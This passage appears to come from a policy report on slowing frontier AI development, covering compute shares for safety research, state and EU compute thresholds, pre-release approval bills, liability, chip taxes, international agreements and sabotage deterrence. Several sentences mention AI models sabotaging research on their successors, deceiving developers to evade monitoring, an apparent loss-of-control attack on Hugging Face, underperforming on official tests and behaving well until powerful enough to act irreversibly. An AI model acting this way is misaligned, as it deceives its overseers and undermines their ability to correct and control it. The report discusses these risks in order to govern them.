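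The effect may be smaller than that. Offering customers 2.7 times as much compute could force the company to cut its prices. A developer also has to buy almost seven chips to add one for research, because the others must be used for something else. If customers don't want the additional service, research becomes very expensive. The objection is therefore strongest while demand for AI exceeds supply. The high price of Anthropic's short-term computing suggests that it did in 2026.

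Some of the compute for safety could come from customers instead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can take. If customers will benefit greatly once development finishes, it is better to take compute from them now than to delay development. If they will benefit less, it makes sense to take some from capabilities research as well.

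In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, with most of the safety work done early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Even under the best rule Gan tested, also cutting capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This seems to be only limited evidence against the AI Futures Project's emphasis on slowing research, because Gan's regulator can't delay capabilities for long and the model leaves out negotiating a more lasting limit, which is what Larsen and Dean most want to do with a year. Companies would also probably resist taking compute from customers more than cutting research, because they would lose current sales.

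In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the blogger ptd (2026) suggests a milder commitment that companies might accept more readily. They would promise to devote 25% of their compute to safety once AI scored 205 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, where the best public model had recently scored 169. ptd chose the share by comparison with what nuclear plants spend on safety and admits that it is not enough. The promise would require little of companies at first, but the AI Futures Project expects AI that scores about 210 to be able to do nearly all white-collar work, so the commitment might take effect very late.

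### Slowing down in one country

Lifland and colleagues described four options for the United States in August, after about a week of work. The simplest was a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. They saw the pause mainly as a way to gain time to set up something better.

The second option would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for transparent safety work. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, a third of the limit in the November plan. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares, so the rule could tighten as software got better. The third option would let companies use models for AI research only if the models had finished training around nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage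 the research that produces its successor.

They preferred the fourth option in principle, a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the law might require that danger to stay below, for instance, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That comes to about 11% over a year, more than six times the yearly risk at which Jones's planner would refuse to start. They acknowledged that such assessments are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them. Audited compute shares are a cruder measure of danger but a less subjective one, because an auditor can count chips.

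A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would turn two of these ideas into law. From April 2027 it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The bill leaves the share and the length of the wait blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they list several weaknesses. Independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the compute limit takes effect. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would be exempt. If software improves tenfold a year, within a year a model just under that threshold would match one that had needed 10^26 FLOP, so developers could do much of their research with exempt models.

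Supporters of a national limit also have to answer the argument about China. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, chips become more important and a lead of a few months in current models becomes less important.

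The arithmetic partly supports Parrack. If China has one unit of compute and puts 64% of it into capabilities research, it uses 0.64 units. The United States, with nine units and a 15% limit, would still use 1.35. But Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute. If five American companies shared the 1.35 units equally, each would have 0.27, less than half of what a single Chinese project would have. The United States could let its companies work together, but that would concentrate power and remove much of the competition between them. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

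Lifland expects a domestic slowdown to be too short, because he believes that researchers need many years to learn how to control superintelligence and that the American lead over China is much shorter. He would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei, who rejects a pause, wants a law that controls the pace of frontier AI development. Their disagreement depends partly on how quickly safety research can succeed.

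### An international delay until 2040

In July, the AI Futures Project had already described a much longer slowdown in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though it thinks the outcome is plausible enough to aim for. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario's premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready.

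The scenario relies on the two countries being extremely open about their AI research. Lawfare introduced it as a way to prevent the racing that mutual suspicion can cause. It called the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how events might unfold. This can reveal gaps that would be easy to miss in a short list of principles, but it can't show how likely the events are, because whoever writes the scenario decides what each government does.

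In theory, the agreement would meet the condition about rivals far better than an American law. It would also let some AI development continue, unlike a permanent ban. A secret project with 100,000 chips might gain little if the legal projects had many times more, but it could be decisive if most of the world's AI chips had been destroyed. Like MIRI's draft treaty, though, the agreement would leave both countries with the chips to resume racing.

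*AI 2040* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. By August, the project thought the opposite order might be better, but its forecasts have since made the international plan look more urgent. In December the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave May 2027 as his median date for AI that could fully automate AI research, and his colleagues gave later dates in 2027. If they are right, a one-year delay would leave little time to negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify it. Judging by the nuclear precedents, such talks may be slow, although governments have never negotiated under a warning of this kind.

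### Who would support it

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) examines the politics of slowing AI development and divides the proposals into input limits, which reduce the resources for development; safety gates, which developers must pass before they continue; and speed limits, which cap progress in a given period. Leicht thinks lasting restraint needs all three in sequence. He thinks a complete pause would be a mistake because development might later resume in worse circumstances.

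Input limits have attracted some unlikely supporters. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, doubts that recursive self-improvement is a serious prospect and wants companies to spend more on good products. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving users. Leicht notes the cynical explanation that Meta is better at distributing ordinary products than at making breakthroughs. A limit on research would suit Meta, which has billions of users and a weaker model, much more than Anthropic or OpenAI, and this might help the law pass.

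Leicht also thinks slowing down could appeal to people who generally dislike regulation. If AI develops too quickly for institutions to cope, a frightened government might close laboratories or take control of the industry. A moderate speed limit could prevent that, and it need not include detailed safety standards. Conversely, someone might want strict safety standards but see no reason to slow down companies that meet them. Supporters of the different kinds of pacing therefore may not have the same allies.

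He expects American politicians to act soon, perhaps without waiting for an agreement with China, and to choose something crude if nobody has prepared a better mechanism. Trump's refusal in September is evidence against this, although the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed that his administration could act quickly when alarmed. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a rule that such a government might accept more easily. Companies would move resources to customers or safety only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of serious risk. They would give up nothing until then, but the rule would work only if the danger were detected in time.

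Leicht's main technical doubt is that companies could easily game input limits. The limits would also be easy to repeal, because the chips would remain in place. If a new government lifted the 15% limit after two years, the developer in the earlier example could raise its research from 60 units to 256 as fast as it could reassign its chips. Companies would have spent those two years enlarging their data centres, so they would gain more from persuading the new government to lift the limit than they would have gained from preventing it.

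## Rules on capabilities, liability and international conduct

Governments could also let companies buy and use as many chips as they like, and instead make rules about the resulting models or the harm they do. These rules should meet the same five conditions, which are that they leave companies most of their profit, bind their rivals too, allow outside checks, tighten as software improves and survive a change of government.

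### Duties that begin at a threshold

The European Union and three American states already use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act generally covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can produce text, sound, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk". AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* adds that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or foreseeing that they will. Developers must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

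The American laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the thresholds of California and New York. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) report the fines.

| Law | Threshold for the main duties | In force from | Largest fine |
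|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York | 10^26 FLOP | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

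The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law's threshold for training compute counts later rounds of training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay below it by splitting the work into stages.

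None of these laws forbids a large training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Compute works for this because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, so regulators still have to examine the models above the threshold.

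A threshold also affects incentives much less than a cap does. Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with the duties costs $20 million and the training run costs $1 billion. A company with a good reason to spend $1 billion will nearly always spend $1.02 billion, and complying would cost about the same for a model ten times larger. Only a company planning a run just above the threshold has much reason to stay below it.

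The American fines are too small to change this. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its largest possible European fine would be about $2 billion. ComplianceHub notes that the Commission's AI Office can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

Better software weakens compute thresholds, just as it weakens caps. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take less than 10^25 in roughly one to two years, which puts it below even the European threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, but California's Department of Technology, which reviews the state's definitions every year, can only recommend changes to the legislature.

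Much also depends on what companies must report. California law treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring may also count, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so the rule on loss of control would not have required OpenAI to report it.

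Illinois will require companies to undergo yearly outside audits starting in January 2028. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy pressure from industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. DLA Piper points out that the Illinois law gives the state no explicit right to see the full audit report.

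AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly sees the Californian law as a way to collect evidence for later rules, but adds that California still has to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has made AI safer. California's is less than a year old, and the EU's enforcement powers began only on 2 August (EUbusiness).

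### Testing and approval before release

Three proposals before the US Congress would go further than reporting. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, takes a different approach, described in Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

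| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over models | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before release | None before the release stage |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government would set safety standards and could block release | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
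| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban would replace approval | The law would forbid superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits | A pause on advanced development |

Requiring approval before release puts pressure on companies just as they are about to earn money from a model. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 10% (an invented figure), each day of waiting would cost the company about $18 million, and a 60-day review would cost $1.1 billion. A company would therefore have a strong incentive to pass on the first attempt and to persuade the regulator to hurry. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) warned that such a requirement would only be as strong as the testing agency's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggested that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government might do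 the tests faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, which they expect to run on time and never crash. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash before January 2025, so strict approval can coexist with a large and profitable industry. But regulators had let Boeing do much of the safety work on its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. AI regulators would face a harder task, because engineers know far more about how aircraft fail than about how AI fails. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that AI regulation would be weaker without scientifically valid tests.

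A rule about release also doesn't cover what a company does with a model before releasing it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before selling a model, but a company could apparently still use an unapproved model to automate its own research. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use too. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the resources companies use for development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

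Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on capabilities doesn't weaken as software improves. Suppose CAISI measured progress with Epoch AI's index, on which the best public model recently scored 169, and allowed a rise of ten points a year. Whatever its researchers discovered, the industry would then take about four years to reach 210, the level at which the AI Futures Project expects AI to do nearly all white-collar work. But CAISI could measure a model only after training, and a company could train it to do badly on the official test or avoid testing it on the tasks it did best. CAISI would therefore probably need to watch compute as well.

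A more immediate problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost at once. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those delayed measures would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to fully automate AI research before then.

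The bill's sponsors are two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a floor that states can build on. The FRONTIER Act had more Republican support when it began in July. At the time, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described its aim as replacing a patchwork of state laws with uniform national standards. Its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the revised version.

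Congress has been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Companies are also trying to shape the legislation. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought the draft might even make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. This gives some support to the critics who suspected commercial motives behind Anthropic's call for slower development.

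Sanders and Casar's ban would leave regulators much less discretion than a speed limit would. A later administration could instruct CAISI to set a high speed limit, but only Congress could repeal a ban. The ban would also cost the leading companies far more, so they would fight it much harder. A government that enforced it would have to decide which traits make a system a precursor of superintelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

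A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could make either approach easier to enforce. It would have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Federal evaluators could ask companies how much of that work no person reviews. A limit on the speed of AI development would need such measurements, though the bill itself wouldn't slow anyone down.

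### Changing what pays

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it can change the company's decision without a regulator approving each model. Suppose a new model would earn its maker $5 billion and carries a 1% chance of a serious accident. The company is worth $300 billion and has to pay for all the damage until its money runs out. The last two columns show the average gain from releasing the model, first for the company and then for everyone, excluding benefits to customers.

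| Damage from an accident | Average damage | Average payment by the company | Company's gain | Everyone's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | −$5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | −$95 billion |

If an accident would do $200 billion of damage, the company would have to pay for all of it, so its interests match everyone else's. Damage beyond $300 billion costs the company nothing, so it releases a model that does more harm than good on average. It also takes too little care. A $2 billion precaution that cut the risk of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, but it would save the company only $1.5 billion. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) set out the general result, which applies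 to any harm larger than the assets of whoever causes it, up to the extreme case of human extinction, when nobody would be left to sue.

Compulsory insurance can partly solve this. If the company in the example had to insure against $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $10 billion, and the company would not release the model. With the $2 billion precaution, the premium would fall to $5 billion, but the company would still make a loss, so it would wait until it found a better precaution.

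Evidence from the oil industry suggests that such requirements work for ordinary accidents. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds or otherwise guarantee that they could pay for environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms with poor records, and pollution problems fell sharply.

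However, no insurer could cover the largest AI risks. The insurance broker Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $700 billion of capital in 2024. A $1 trillion accident would bankrupt them all. Insurers also set premiums from past losses, and there has never been an AI catastrophe. When American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, Congress dealt with the same difficulty by limiting their liability. Owners now have to insure each site for $500 million and share the cost of larger accidents up to a total of about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that. A government that wanted AI companies to grow could be tempted to do the same.

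In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. If a careless practice leads to 50 small accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe, an extra $20 billion for each small accident would make the company pay for the whole risk. This depends on small accidents coming first and on courts estimating how close each one came to disaster. It would also be less useful against a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do something irreversible.

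Current state laws on frontier AI make little use of liability. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws don't let private people sue under them, although people may still have claims under older law. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, which seems to describe the attack on Hugging Face. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that a company should have foreseen the harm.

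A tax would change the incentive even if no accident had happened yet. In the earlier example, the developer stops at about 720,000 chips when each costs $20,000 a year. A yearly tax of $20,000 per chip would double that cost, and the developer would stop at 360,000. Unlike a cap, the tax would still let the developer buy more chips if it found an unusually valuable use for them. But a smuggled chip would escape the tax, so the developer would have as much reason to cheat as under a cap of 360,000. If the yearly cost of a chip fell to $10,000, the government would have to raise the tax to $30,000 to keep the developer at the same number.

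The right tax is very hard to determine. If the second 360,000 chips raised the yearly risk of extinction by one in a million, the added risk would cost Americans $3.4 billion a year at Jones's value of $10 million per life, which would justify a tax of about $9,400 per chip. If they raised it by one in 100,000, the tax would be $94,000, nearly five times the cost of the chip. Taxes have reduced pollution when governments could measure it. A review of 21 carbon pricing schemes by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) found that they cut emissions by 5% to 21%, but no one has comparable evidence for a tax on dangerous AI.

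Taxes and liability still allow companies to make large profits, and they make risk more expensive without requiring the government to choose which projects go ahead. They constrain foreign rivals less, because a government can sue or tax a foreign company that sells AI to its citizens, but not one that operates only in its own country and works for that country's army.

### Amodei's four levels of agreement

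In September 2026 Dario Amodei ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries from most to least feasible. This table follows his order, as Huamani and Chan report it, and the other columns may help explain why each step is harder than the last.

| Agreement | What each country would give up | What its rival would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Very little | Whether secret weapons programmes exist |
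| Tests of models before release, perhaps under a global standards body | Some time and some secrecy | Whether the tests were honest |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Part of the gain from automated research | What chips inside AI companies are doing |
| Full pacing or a pause | Most of the gain from new models | Every large group of chips |

Governments can accept a ban on uses they don't think they need. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to change its plans or admit an inspector. Such promises may still prevent some accidents, but the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that they do little to stop a government that wants to cheat.

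Amodei thinks that a speed limit would be much more useful and that a country could accept one without becoming less secure. He wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. He compared it to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

A speed limit on AI development is only partly comparable to a limit on missiles. A country that agrees to have no more than 1,000 missiles keeps the ones it has, and its rival can count them from space. The effects of a speed limit depend more on who is ahead. If the leader is six months ahead and both countries slow down threefold, the follower needs 18 months to reach the leader's present position. The follower may feel that the agreement has locked in its inferiority, as the Soviet Union did about the Baruch Plan.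 But if self-improving AI would otherwise widen the gap every month, the follower has a strong reason to accept the limit, while the leader would be giving up a growing advantage. The leader might agree mainly because it feared losing control of its own AI.

Amodei considered a full pause the most difficult agreement and acknowledged that it would be hard to get China to cooperate on any of these steps. A broad pause also rewards cheating the most, since one secret project could overtake everyone who complied. The higher levels therefore depend on verification that doesn't yet exist, although countries could develop it while keeping to the easier agreements. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the United States support international work on verification tools.

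### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe how states could restrain each other without a treaty. A country that feared a rival was about to gain overwhelming power from AI could sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying and hidden cyberattacks on the training run, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. If every leading country expected this response, none would try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that countries explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres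 away from cities and consider inspections.

The idea meets the condition about rivals unusually well because it does not depend on anyone's consent. It also makes the scale of frontier AI a restraint, since a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide or defend.

Critics of the plan mostly doubt that the threat would work as intended. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this plan requires a country to strike a rival that has attacked nobody. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies who watched chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in software, or mistake ordinary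 research for one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives were worse.

Whether a threat to attack is believable depends heavily on how well a government can observe its rival's project. Suppose a government thinks the project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. An attack would stop the project four times out of five, but would carry a 5% chance of starting an equally terrible war. Attacking lowers the total danger from 10% to about 7%. But if the government is only one-third sure that the project is what it seems, leaving it alone carries a danger of just over 3%, while attacking it carries a danger of almost 6%. A rival that kept its adversaries uncertain could therefore continue its project.

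Nobody has tested this kind of deterrence on AI. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, and it is discouraging. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq began a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Sabotage might delay a project but also convince its owners to try harder and hide it better. Threats could be more useful as a reason to negotiate, since two countries that feared each other's sabotage would both gain from inspections that made it unnecessary.

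### Building defences first

Other proposals would reduce the harm from dangerous abilities, on the assumption that these will spread. Governments and companies would repair software before criminals could attack it, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to run essential services without computers. Companies would lose no income, and some would earn money by selling the defences. These measures would not require rivals to inspect each other. A new government could cut the budget, but the repaired software and the stockpiles would remain.

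The best evidence comes from computer security. In August 2025, in the final of a competition held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Anthropic repaired 18,000 problems in its own systems during its six-week delay, which shows that a company can now do this on a large scale. These results show that AI can find and fix weaknesses, but not that fewer attacks succeed afterwards. An attacker needs only one machine that its owner hasn't updated, and a hospital network that updates 95% of its 10,000 computers within a month still has 500 open to attack.

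Screening DNA orders has some experimental support too. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs might fail to recognise them. Many of the designs got through, but after the programs' makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The remaining 3% could still be dangerous, and a buyer may find a supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

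How much time defenders have to prepare depends on how fast abilities spread. If software improves threefold to tenfold a year, the compute needed for a new ability falls to a hundredth in about two to four years. Defenders could use early access to the strongest models to prepare during that time. Some preparations will take longer, especially where many organisations have to replace old equipment. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

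There is no evidence that such defences would work against a superintelligence that people could not control. A vaccine stockpile can protect against a known kind of attack, but a system much more capable than its opponents could look for one that nobody had prepared for. Defences are more promising against criminals and small groups using AI that many people already have. These defences are public goods. A company that makes the internet safer can charge its customers but not everyone else who benefits, so governments would have to pay for much of the work. A tax on chips could provide the money, and in the earlier example it would raise about $7.2 billion a year from one developer.
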